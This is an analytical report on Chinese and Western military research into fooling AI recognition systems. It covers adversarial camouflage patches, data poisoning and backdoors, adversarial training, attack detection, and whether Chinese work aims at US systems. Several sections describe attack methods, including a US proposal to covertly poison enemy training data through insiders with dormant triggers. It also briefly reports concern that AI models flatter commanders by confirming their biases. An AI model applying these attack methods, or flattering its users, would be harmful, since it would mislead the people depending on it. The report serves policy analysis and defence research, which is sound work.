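*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET report, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looks most closely at the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA members and researchers at its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 came from ministries, other companies or writers with no stated affiliation. Most of the articles were written for Chinese specialists, so their authors had little reason to mislead foreign readers.

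Many Chinese researchers doubted that current AI was robust enough for the battlefield. They warned that networks trained on too little data are easy to fool with adversarial examples, and that an enemy could poison the training data. Some feared that camouflage and false optical targets could deceive China's sensors.

The PLA also lacks suitable data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and exercises don't reach the scale or intensity of real combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data exists only on paper. Even in a war, enemy deception would make it hard to label new data correctly. Other researchers pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, and that China lacks common standards for such tests.

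Adversarial examples were only one worry among many. Bresnick lists eight examples of concern about explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a model gave an answer, but only two about robustness and security. When an author recommended developing a technology, Bresnick treated this as a sign that China was weak in it, because openly criticising the PLA can harm a career. This inference is reasonable, but some of the recommendations may have been routine. Bresnick also warns that the authors may not know about secret systems, and that censorship may have distorted the sample.

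Bresnick's search terms probably distorted it too. They paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favours articles on strategy and could easily miss a technical paper on image recognition.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* is a 2021 review by Sun, Chen and colleagues. Four of the five researchers worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and the other, Chen Jin, was at the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing Information. They explain that satellites and drones produce more pictures than analysts can interpret in time, so AI is gradually entering intelligence work. They expect many future platforms to recognise targets on board.

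Sun and colleagues describe how an enemy could attack at every stage, from a poisoned network that the developers download to a backdoor in the finished system's operating software. They consider recognition the most dangerous stage, because many attacks at that point require no knowledge of the model or its training data. In a demonstration with radar image files, changes too small for a person to see made a network label a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier as a ZIL-131 lorry. They also note that a specially designed pattern on a target is cheaper and more flexible than conventional stealth, which is a reason to use such patterns as well as to fear them.

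### Teaching officers to overrule AI

PLA writers also rely on commanders to catch AI's mistakes. A *PLA Daily* article preferred a division of labour in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

In April 2025, *PLA Daily* proposed simulations and war games to teach officers when to overrule AI, and warned that commanders who depend on AI can amplify the biases in its training data. Defense One reports that later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between officers and their tools, presumably meaning that both should understand a situation the same way. Recent guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data, and these rules feed into training scenarios, reviews after exercises and performance scores. Tracking data could help against poisoning, because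 a unit that knows where each picture came from can find and remove suspect ones.

The worry has since extended to AI that flatters its users. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* called this a "severe threat" to military decisions. The newspaper said that models trained on human feedback may confirm a user's prejudices and ignore alternatives. This can happen without any enemy action, but an enemy could exploit it. If a commander already expects an attack in the north, a few decoys there might be enough for the AI to confirm that expectation.

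In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted 45 *PLA Daily* articles in 2018 that gave commanders the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. But the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513. If all the articles on commanders' authority belong to that coverage, their share rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim searched for keywords and phrases, and says the counts show the institution's public position rather than what officers privately believe.

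Lim also sees a contradiction between this position and the recent purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Officers without such experience may find it harder to judge when a machine is wrong.

Even a good officer can overrule only what the software reports, so protection against patterns that hide objects has to begin in the software.

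### Training against the worst disturbance

Adversarial training is the best-known technical defence. *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews it in detail. Five of the seven authors were at Yantai University, a civilian institution, but the corresponding author, Wang Haipeng, was at the PLA's Naval Aviation University, and a defence science fund paid for part of the work.

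The standard formula is

min_θ E[ max_(δ ∈ B(x, ε)) L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The disturbance δ can be any change in the set B, which limits its size to ε. The loss L is high when the model gives a wrong answer, and E is the average over the training pictures.

The inner step, max, searches for the disturbance that raises the loss most. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random disturbance within the limit and applies the fast gradient sign method several times in small steps. After each step, it cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The outer step, min, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the disturbed picture. Because this changes the model, the inner step has to search again in the next round.

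In the first section's toy example, the tank photograph scored 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car". Its loss, taken as the negative logarithm of the share for the correct label, was 0.17. The attack raised the loss to 2.31, so a perfect inner step would find a disturbance that raises it at least as much. The outer step could then make the weights for "tank" and "car" more alike. If their average difference fell from 0.05 to 0.02 per pixel, the same attack would close the gap between the "tank" and "car" scores by 2 points instead of 5. With the original scores unchanged, the attacked picture would score 3 for "tank" and 2 for each of the others, so the classifier would still label it correctly.

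In practice, the original scores would probably change too, because those small differences also helped the classifier tell tanks from cars in ordinary pictures. Sui and colleagues report that more robust models tend to be less accurate on undisturbed pictures.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose a normal classifier is right on 95 per cent of ordinary pictures and 10 per cent of attacked ones, and adversarial training changes these figures to 90 and 60 per cent. The trained model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than one picture in eleven has been attacked. A force might still choose it when attacks are rarer, since the targets an enemy bothers to disguise are likely to be important.

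Training also takes much longer. With ten rounds in the inner step, the computer runs each picture forwards and backwards through the network about eleven times instead of once. According to *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of how AI withstands and recovers from failures and attacks, some robust training methods require more than ten times as much computation as normal training.

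Researchers have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. One method that Sui and colleagues describe, TRADES, uses the loss

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x_adv) ‖ f(x))

CE, the cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions on the ordinary picture, x. KL measures how far the model's prediction for the attacked picture, x_adv, differs from its prediction for x. A larger λ puts more weight on consistency and less on ordinary accuracy. Another method sets a separate limit for each picture, raising it from zero until the model makes a mistake. Stopping training early can also help, because a model is often most robust before training has fully converged.

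The usual version of adversarial training is poorly suited to defending against camouflage because it prepares the model for small changes to every pixel, whereas a painted pattern makes large changes to part of the picture. The inner step can search for harmful patches instead, but the strongest patches from Wuhan University and the launch-vehicle academy still worked against models trained on patched pictures.

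### Cleaning pictures and detecting attacks

A defender can also act before or after the model does its work. Gao and colleagues, at the National University of Defense Technology, group the defences for radar images by where they act:

| Where it acts | What it does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Cleans or rebuilds the picture | Requires no change to the model | Lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures |
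| Model | Changes the training or design, for example by adversarial training | Works well against known types of attack | Training takes a long time |
| Output | Looks for signs of an attack in the model's responses | Requires no change to the model | Cannot recognise the target by itself |

Cleaning an image too lightly can leave a faint disturbance in place, but cleaning it too heavily removes details that the model needs. To remove a patch, the defender has to find it and then cover it or fill it in from its surroundings. Van Etten's tests on overhead images suggest that a conspicuous patch may be easy to find. But covering it also hides the part of the vehicle underneath, and covering a pattern that spans the whole vehicle would leave almost nothing to recognise.

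Sun and colleagues describe four ways to detect an attacked picture. The defender can run several networks and treat strong disagreement between them as suspicious, or compare a network's internal activity on the picture with its activity on normal pictures. A generative model, trained to produce pictures like those in the training data, can be used to check whether a new picture is unusual. The defender can also alter the picture, for example by rotating it, and see whether the model's output changes.

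That last check would probably be weak against adversarial camouflage. Designers often compute patterns that still work when the picture is altered, so the model may give the same wrong answer to every version of it. Comparing several networks may also fail if a pattern that fools one fools the others.

An alarm can send the picture to an analyst, though it does not identify the target. Detection is therefore useful to the officers in *PLA Daily*'s war games, who otherwise see only what the software reports.

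Sui and colleagues describe research on "unadversarial" patches and textures, which a program designs to lower a model's loss instead of raising it. These patterns make an object easier to recognise in bad weather or poor light. A force could paint such patterns on its own vehicles so that its drones would recognise the vehicles as friendly, but the patterns might also help the enemy's software.

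Poisoning is harder to detect after training. Sun and colleagues explain that engineers cannot read a network's weights the way they read ordinary program code, so they can find the damage only when the model gives wrong answers. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger may cause no errors during testing, so it is especially important to check the data before training.

### A hardened radar model

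Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) combined several defences in a Shanghai study, *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*. They worked on software that recognises aircraft from high-resolution range profiles. A range profile is a series of numbers that gives the strength of the radar echo from each part of a target along the radar's line of sight. It contains much less detail than a picture.

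Shen Tong and Chen Jingxian were at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, one of the most common affiliations in Bresnick's 59 articles. Zhong Ping was at a national laboratory for automatic target recognition in Changsha. Their paper is therefore better evidence of military interest in defence than one from an ordinary university.

They put three defences in a row:

1. Fast adversarial training prepares the network for attacked profiles, using a quicker inner search than the standard method.
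2. A denoising autoencoder, a second network that has learned to rebuild clean data from disturbed data, cleans each new profile.
3. An anomaly detector checks for attacks that got past the first two defences.

The team tested the system on 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target. The defences cut the attack success rate to 9.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on undisturbed profiles by 2.1 percentage points. Recognition took less than 20 per cent longer. Speed matters because an air-defence radar may have only seconds to identify an aircraft.

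The defences reduce accuracy only slightly, but telling three types of aircraft apart is easier than identifying aircraft in a crowded sky. Gao and colleagues list other Chinese studies of range profiles that use a Yak-42 airliner, a Cessna business jet and an An-26 transport, which differ considerably in size. Two similar fighters would be harder to tell apart, and the defences might then reduce accuracy more. Shen and colleagues used standard attacks, namely the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a transferred black-box attack. An enemy who knew about the autoencoder and the detector could design an attack to get past both.

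The study still fills a gap, because none of the nine defences that Gao and colleagues compared in 2023 was tested on range profiles, although their tables list four attacks on this kind of data. Across both kinds of radar data, they list 18 studies of attacks and nine of defences. This imbalance is weak evidence in the dispute over motives, because researchers need an attack to test any defence.

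### Cars, faces and power grids

Civilian users have their own reasons to want robust AI. Sui and colleagues warn that a malicious pattern could cause a self-driving car to have a serious accident. Li and colleagues also cite power grids and medicine, where a fault or an attack could endanger the public, and finance and network security, where criminals keep inventing new methods. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud faces real attackers every day, unlike the PLA, which has to imagine most of its attackers in peacetime.

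*Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Tsinghua University, developed attacks to find weaknesses and build more robust models. One attack on face recognition needs only the system's final decision. It searches for a small change to a photograph that makes the system accept the wrong person or fail to recognise the right one, using the result of each attempt to choose the next change. Dong also tested it on a commercial system. Suppliers have an interest in finding such weaknesses before criminals do, because face recognition can control access to phones, payments and buildings.

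Dong's adversarial distributional training changes the inner step of adversarial training. It learns a range of harmful disturbances for each picture instead of finding the single worst one, which should make it harder for an attacker to succeed with a slightly different method. Dong also built a benchmark that compares attacks and defences by robustness curves, which can show, for example, how accuracy falls as an attack gets stronger. This allows a fairer comparison than a single figure, since one model may do better against weak attacks and another against strong ones.

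Attackers can use the same research. Dong's thesis includes the momentum method for making adversarial examples transfer to unknown models, and the launch-vehicle academy later cited that method in its work on disguising tanks and warships. The academy didn't need Dong's help or consent because the method was already public. Knowledge also moves in the other direction, since anyone building a self-driving car can read the reviews by Sun, Gao and their colleagues.

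Chinese companies now also sell protection for large language models. According to Defense One, Tencent Cloud simulates attacks on customers' models and offers tools to block prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Qi'anxin sells similar protection. These products serve a large commercial market but do little to help a drone recognise a lorry painted to deceive it.

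Li and colleagues recommend giving AI resilience a defined role in national security as well as in industry, and they mention "cognitive confrontation", a term that can cover struggles over information and opinion. But most of their examples are civilian, and the main problems they identify would affect any user. Tests usually take place in laboratories and measure one thing at a time, while a real system may face an attack, bad data and a broken component all at once. They also found much less research on recovering from a successful attack than on preventing one.

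## Is the research aimed mainly at US systems?

Chinese researchers publish both attacks on AI models and defences against them. One way to read all this work is that it prepares the PLA to fight the United States, and that even the research on robustness mainly serves to find weaknesses in US systems. This claim has four parts:

1. The research attacks AI models.
2. Its purpose is offensive.
3. Its targets are American.
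4. The wish to exploit American systems is the main reason for the research.

The claim is true only if all four of its parts are true. If each part were 80 per cent likely, given the parts before it, the whole claim would be about 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴). Much of the research clearly attacks models, so the dispute is about purpose, target and main reason.

### Attacking a model to protect a force

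Computer scientists call a pattern on an aircraft an attack if it makes a model give a wrong answer, but in military terms it is usually a form of protection. It destroys nothing and has an effect only when an enemy points a camera at the aircraft.

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, write that a military could use printed patches to attack an adversary's detectors, and that the patches could also "act as passive defence". The researchers, from the University of New South Wales in Canberra, wanted a substitute for traditional camouflage, which they consider impractical for aircraft. They tested their patches on five photographs. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision for aircraft was almost 100 per cent without a patch, about 69 per cent with a plain white or black patch, and 7 per cent with a computed patch that they had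 also made harder for people to notice.

Counts of attack research also depend on the technical meaning of "attack". Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classifies methods for evading face recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, although many people who use them only want privacy.

Protection can still help an offensive. A hidden missile launcher survives to fire, and a disguised ship can get close to its target. A May 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute cites the film *Master and Commander*, in which a British captain disguises a warship as a whaler to lure a French frigate. Whether camouflage is offensive depends on what the force does while hidden, which a paper on computing a camouflage pattern rarely makes clear. Data poisoning is much harder to describe as protection, because the attacker has to corrupt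 the enemy's own system, perhaps years before any battle.

### The case for an American target

The best evidence that the research is aimed mainly at US systems comes from PLA writing on strategy. The 2025 *PLA Daily* article that listed enemy data, algorithms and computing power as targets named no country, but Fedasiuk found more specific statements elsewhere. PLA officers often write that US forces are vulnerable to data poisoning. Some call data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its services. Papers and textbooks from Chinese defence universities discuss using machine learning against Locust and Gremlins, two US drone-swarm projects.

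The textbooks are especially strong evidence because the PLA teaches from them. At least some Chinese military authors therefore have US systems in mind when they write about attacking data and networks. The swarm example is weaker evidence because it involves using machine learning against a swarm, rather than exploiting the swarm's own machine learning.

Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA's purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024 also emphasized AI that would counter the US military, though they report no request for camouflage against AI.

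The researchers' employers also support the claim. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (Duan, Chen and colleagues) is another vehicle study led by the Adv-Camou paper's first author. Seven of its eight researchers belonged to the PLA's Army Military Transportation University or Army Engineering University. The eighth, Chen Jialin, worked at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a second arms developer after the launch-vehicle academy. Chen Yuwei's wargame named American aircraft, though they were the attackers and the pattern protected a Chinese-style defender.

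Singer and Graham argue more broadly in Defense One that Chinese tools for testing models "also sharpen tradecraft" for use against an opponent's algorithms. The argument is technically sound, because a laboratory that hardens a detector through adversarial training also learns how to fool one.

But a tool can be useful for attack even if it was built for another purpose. Wise and Plested computed their aircraft camouflage with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library. Their study is an Australian example of the overlap that Singer and Graham describe, but it doesn't show that the library's developers intended it for hiding warplanes.

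A defender of the claim could add that PLA researchers have reason to disguise their motives. The Army team behind Adv-Camou wrote about self-driving cars and privacy, and readers may reasonably doubt that these were its only concerns. But if readers accept every stated military purpose and dismiss every civilian one as a cover, no stated purpose could ever count against the claim.

### The case for other motives

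The size of the field makes it harder to argue that the research is aimed mainly at US systems. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning*, a statistical page on research in English, counts 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, compared with 6,064 for the United States. If "mainly" means more than half, about 4,500 of the Chinese articles would have to stem from a wish to exploit US systems.

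None of the ten organisations with the most articles belongs to the PLA. Nine are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 articles and Tsinghua University with 384, and the other is in Singapore. Tencent has 128 and Alibaba 125, close to Microsoft's 140, and these companies have customers to protect. The count leaves out articles in Chinese, such as the launch-vehicle academy's, so it probably understates the military share. Even so, that share seems unlikely to be large enough to make US systems the main driver of the whole field.

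The claim that the research is aimed mainly at US systems is more plausible for papers from PLA academies and arms makers, though other motives could also explain that work. Bresnick's study of 59 articles found authors worried about the weaknesses of China's own AI, and US forces give them good reason to worry.

The U.S. Naval Institute article urges the US Navy to paint its ships, and even change their outlines, so that Chinese software fails to recognise them. It also mentions satellite images of missile ranges in western China with full mock-ups of American aircraft carriers and destroyers, which the PLA may use to test recognition software. If the PLA wants missiles that can recognise a US carrier, it needs software that still works after the US Navy repaints it. The research would then be a response to the United States, but its purpose would be to protect Chinese AI rather than to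 exploit American AI.

Singer and Graham also write that the PLA's work on deceiving AI reflects the lessons of the war in Ukraine, where sensors cover most of the battlefield. An army could draw those lessons without having a particular opponent in mind.

Attack papers are also a normal step towards defence. *RAUCA* (2024), a Chinese study of vehicle camouflage, acknowledges that attackers could use its method against self-driving and transport systems. As a remedy, it proposes training detectors on the camouflage and testing them against it before release. The funding was mostly civilian, including money from the National Natural Science Foundation, the national research programme, Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen. That doesn't rule out a military interest, and some grants carry the initials HIT, presumably for the Harbin Institute of Technology, which reports to the ministry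 that oversees the defence industry.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Both cases rely on facts that fit more than one motive. A fact helps to decide between motives only if it is more likely under one of them, and the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(fact | aim is to exploit US systems) / P(fact | other aim)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a team wants to exploit US systems, then learns that the team tested its patterns on a public model. If 90 per cent of researchers with that aim test on public models, and 95 per cent of other researchers do, the observer should lower the estimate only to 49 per cent. If the observer instead learns that the team trained its model on footage from US military drones, and 20 per cent of researchers with that aim would do this but only 1 per cent of others, the estimate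 should rise to 95 per cent.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What the researchers want readers and funders to believe | Military teams may prefer a civilian purpose, and civilian teams may add a military one to attract money |
| Model attacked | The intended victim, if the model or its data comes from one country's forces | Researchers everywhere use the same public models |
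| Scenario | Which opponent the researchers imagined | The opponent may be the one attacking |
| Funding | Who thought the work worth paying for | General science grants also support work with military uses |
| Balance of attack and defence papers | Whether a field leans towards attacks | Attacks may be easier to publish in every country |

The choice of which model to attack could be the best evidence of whether the research is aimed at US systems, but so far it has provided very little. The Chinese studies described above used public networks such as YOLO, Faster R-CNN and ResNet. The PLA Army team's test on Clarifai involved an American model, but it was a commercial one. None of these studies attacked a model from a US military system or a substitute trained on US military images.

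Testing on public models is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because a team that wanted to fool American reconnaissance would probably publish tests on the same models as everyone else. The PLA presumably has no copy of the software in a US drone, and if it had one, it would not say so in a journal.

Scenarios are more informative, as long as the reader notes who is attacking whom. A study of corrupting US training data in peacetime would strongly support the claim. A wargame in which a pattern hides an airfield from US aircraft shows that the author sees the United States as a likely enemy, but that is also consistent with wanting to survive an American attack.

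Funding can be good evidence of a funder's interests when the money comes from a military body with a narrow purpose. A defence science fund paid for part of Sui and colleagues' review of adversarial training, so someone in the Chinese defence system wanted to know about defences. The US Army's research laboratory helped pay for an American study of hiding vehicles, so it is likewise interested in that subject.

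### How many attack papers are there for each defence paper?

If Chinese researchers published far more attacks than defences, this might suggest that they care more about exploiting models than protecting them. Judging whether their ratio is unusual requires a baseline, and Zhang, at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, has published one for AI security as a whole. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews from leading security conferences and found 644 attacks and 518 defences, or 1.24 attacks for every defence. In another 15 surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 attacks per defence, and the ratios ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

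Research on images leans much further towards attacks. Among the papers covered by the 16 reviews, those from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, included 4.6 attacks for every defence. The ratio was 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV, two other vision conferences. Adversarial camouflage is part of this research, so a large majority of attacks would be normal in any country.

Zhang offers several non-military explanations. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks, on many models, without making the system slow or inaccurate. Each new model is also a new target for attackers. Companies may also keep their defences secret, so the published record shows fewer defences than exist.

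The nearest Chinese figure comes from Gao and colleagues' radar review, which covers 18 attacks and nine defences. That ratio of 2 is slightly below the average in Zhang's surveys. Even compared with the lower ratio of 1.24, the difference could be due to chance. If 55 per cent of all papers are about attacks, a random sample of 27 would contain 18 or more attack papers about one time in six.

Neither large count is enough to test the claim. Zhang separates attacks from defences but does not break them down by country, while Emerging Technology Observatory gives figures by country but does not separate attacks from defences. A proper test would classify Chinese and American articles by the same rules and compare military authors with civilian ones in each country. It would also need a rule for counting camouflage, because if every pattern that hides a friendly vehicle counts as an attack,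 a force's research will look more aggressive the more it does to protect its vehicles.

### Camouflage research in the United States, Norway and the Netherlands

The claim also implies that Chinese research differs from work elsewhere, so the two should be compared. Researchers in NATO countries published military or army-linked research on camouflage against AI before most of the Chinese studies appeared.

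In *CAMOU*, one of the earliest studies and one linked to the US Army, researchers looked for a pattern that would hide a simulated vehicle from a detector. The simulator gave no gradient to guide the search, so they trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and detector together, then searched for the pattern to which this network gave the lowest detection score. The pattern hid vehicles in many tests and worked in other surroundings, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

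*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) is mainly about self-driving cars. It credits CAMOU with the first physical camouflage for vehicles and says research on attacking vehicle detectors has a "huge impact on military applications". The same technical result can therefore matter to both car makers and armies, whatever the researchers intended.

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research also had a project on objects that recognition software would miss or mislabel, according to Digital Trends' *U.S. Navy is working on making its fleet invisible to computerized surveillance*.

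In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019), Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues in Norway asked whether a navy could design camouflage to confuse "artificially intelligent" weapons. They trained one network to tell military ships from civilian ones, and a second to produce patterns that would make the first fail. The patterns were very effective against the network they were designed to fool.

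A year later, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, tried to fool several classifiers at once. Most of the team worked at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They trained some of the classifiers on 93,000 photographs from a ship enthusiasts' website, 25,000 of them showing military vessels. They then took photographs of frigates and marked an area where a crew might paint a pattern. As controls, they filled the area with an image of part of a cruise ship or with a checkerboard, and the classifiers still recognised the frigates as military.

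The researchers trained one of their generators using four classifiers together, aiming to push each classifier's confidence in the label "military" below 25 per cent, because an uncertain classification might be enough to stop an enemy from acting. They report that this approach weakened a wider range of classifiers, though they show results for only six test images. They call a pattern that works against unknown classifiers the ultimate goal.

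The Chinese launch-vehicle academy did something similar in 2025 when it tried to make tanks and warships pass as civilian cars, though the Norwegians chose a more believable disguise for a warship.

The Dutch study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), dealt with aircraft. The researchers worked at the research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities. They reasoned that a patch may protect an aircraft even if a person would notice it at once, because software often screens drone footage first.

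They attacked YOLOv2 on DOTA, the public set of aerial images that Lian and colleagues later used to train their detectors. Their patches were image files, and they did not test a printed one. The table gives the detector's average precision:

| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

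The large patch hid aircraft best, but much of its effect came from covering them. The small patch relied more on its pattern. Lian and colleagues' 2022 formula has the same three parts as the Dutch formula, except that it lowers the average objectness score instead of the highest.

Chinese researchers have cited both the Norwegian and the Dutch work, which suggests that they took up an international research topic that European defence laboratories had already published openly on. The citations don't establish their motives, because researchers can borrow a method for a different purpose.

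Adhikari and colleagues also explain why one laboratory may work on both attack and defense. They expected camouflage and detectors to improve in response to each other. While studying the attack, they were also building a system to warn operators of possible patches and use the operators' corrections to make the detector harder to fool.

### Newer Western studies

Western military interest has continued. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) asked how effective a pattern remains when an ordinary workshop has to make it. Six of the seven researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University and the seventh, Celso de Melo, was at the US Army Research Laboratory, which paid for part of the work. The researchers present the paper as a study of how well detectors resist attack, and also mention military camouflage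 as a possible use.

They measured success with a stricter formula than usual:

success = (vehicles newly hidden − vehicles newly revealed) / vehicles detected before

If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles, and a pattern hides 40 of them but reveals five that the detector missed, the success rate is (40 − 5) / 80, or 44 per cent.

A pattern covering the whole vehicle, with no limits on colour or detail, scored 70 per cent in realistic computer-generated images. A practical version scored 45 per cent. It used only five colours in blocks about 15 cm wide and left areas such as the windows clear, so that a crew could apply it as stickers. Random blocks in five colours, without the clear areas, scored 20 per cent. Changing the vehicle's shape alone scored 79 per cent, but the changes were so large that the researchers considered them impractical.

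*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, from March 2026, has seven authors, including two Army Research Laboratory scientists, de Melo again and Shuowen Hu. It presents two kinds of disguise. One copies a vehicle's immediate surroundings, which suits a parked vehicle but would require repainting after every move. The other copies something common to the whole setting, such as blue sky for an aircraft. The method lowered the detector's average precision by more than 38 per cent.

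The American study's introduction emphasises the danger that such attacks pose to self-driving vehicles, and lists "defense intelligence" among the uses of vehicle detection. The PLA Army team also gave self-driving cars as its reason for choosing a vehicle in its Adv-Camou paper. A reader who suspects that this explanation is a cover in the Chinese paper has equal reason to suspect it in the American one.

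Researchers from the German Fraunhofer institute IOSB presented *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* at a military conference in Bath in May 2026. The paper openly states its military purpose, calling adversarial camouflage a potential capability for friendly forces and a threat in enemy hands. It also recommends using the patterns to test one's own detectors. In computer-generated images, a detector's average precision was 0.70 when clothing had a random pattern and 0.26 when it had one of the adversarial designs in the same colours. The researchers do not claim that the design would hide a real person.

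### American proposals to attack Chinese AI

American officials discussed enemy AI as a target years before *PLA Daily* published its three-part scheme. At a 2019 conference covered in Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Mike Kramer, who headed a technology branch at a Pentagon organisation, called enemy autonomy "an attack surface". He wanted to attack "the autonomy, not just the platform", using methods such as hacking, jamming and deception.

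Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University made the same case using the AI stack, a diagram the university had designed to help people build AI. It shows that an AI's decisions depend on machine learning, which needs data, which in turn needs computing power. Shaneman argued that an attacker could bring down the whole stack by disrupting any one layer. The PLA's list of data, algorithms and computing power largely matches these layers. PLA writers may have borrowed the idea or developed it independently, but it was not uniquely Chinese.

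Other proposals name China as the target. Fedasiuk, whose 2021 article is a main source for the argument that the Chinese research is aimed mainly at US systems, also recommended that the United States invest more in research that "exploits Chinese system vulnerabilities" while strengthening its own AI. A 2025 opinion article in C4ISRNET compared polluting the data of Chinese language models to the foil strips that blinded German radar. One suggestion was to give new US weapons misleading names, so that searches for them would return useless results.

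The most detailed proposal is *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute in June 2025. In it, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of military AI in countries such as China and Russia. An enemy drone might then misidentify American vehicles. Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the other side would give the best chance of success, and also considers access through laboratories, contractors and universities. The corruption could build up slowly to avoid detection, or stay dormant until triggered.

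Conti would carry this out in peacetime under the US law on covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. The article also considers the risk that an enemy might keep using a damaged system and could blame the United States if it killed civilians. The article is far more specific than the advice on bad data that Xu and Shi gave in *PLA Daily* in 2021.

Conti writes in a personal capacity, so the article is not evidence of US policy, and neither is the U.S. Naval Institute's article on painting ships. Both are comparable to signed articles in Chinese military newspapers, which are also poor evidence of policy. A few such newspaper articles don't prove that Chinese robustness research aims mainly at the United States, just as these two don't prove that American research aims mainly at China.

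Smaller countries also have a financial reason to consider the idea. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia cannot match larger powers' spending on AI and should instead specialise in breaking theirs. The essay's two proposals exploit an enemy system's need for data and its reliance on predictable behaviour.

### American programmes for robust AI

The United States also funds research on defending AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop protection against adversarial examples. IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, created TrojAI to find backdoors in models. Singer and Graham list both programs among the foundations for an American response to the PLA.

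A later DARPA programme, *SABER*, tries to find out how much these dangers matter in the field. DARPA notes that researchers usually test patches and poisoning under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore remain largely unknown.

SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is especially concerned about enemies who combine several kinds of attack, and says there is no well-developed way to test AI systems already in service.

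The SABER team will need techniques and tools for attacking AI. Singer and Graham's point about Chinese testing software applies here too, since people who learn to break American models also learn skills that could help them break Chinese ones. But SABER's stated purpose is defensive, and the programme makes sense on those terms. RealAI's testing software should also be considered defensive unless there is separate evidence that someone has used it for attack.

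An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a permanent cell to monitor and assess adversaries' AI. Knowing how a foreign system works would help the Pentagon defend against it and attack it.

### What sets the Chinese work apart

Side by side, the Chinese and Western studies look much alike:

| Study | Main institutions | Stated aim | Models attacked |
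|---|---|---|---|
| Løkken and colleagues, 2020 | Norwegian Defence Research Establishment | Make frigates pass as civilian ships | ResNet classifiers |
| Adhikari and colleagues, 2020 | TNO, Dutch defence ministry | Hide military aircraft from drones | YOLOv2 |
| Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2024 | Carnegie Mellon, US Army Research Laboratory | Test detectors, with military camouflage as a possible use | YOLOv5, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN |
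| Duan and colleagues (Adv-Camou), 2024 | PLA ground-force universities | Secure recognition and privacy | Public classifiers, Clarifai |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | Disguise military targets from reconnaissance | VGG-16, ResNet-50, YOLOv5 |
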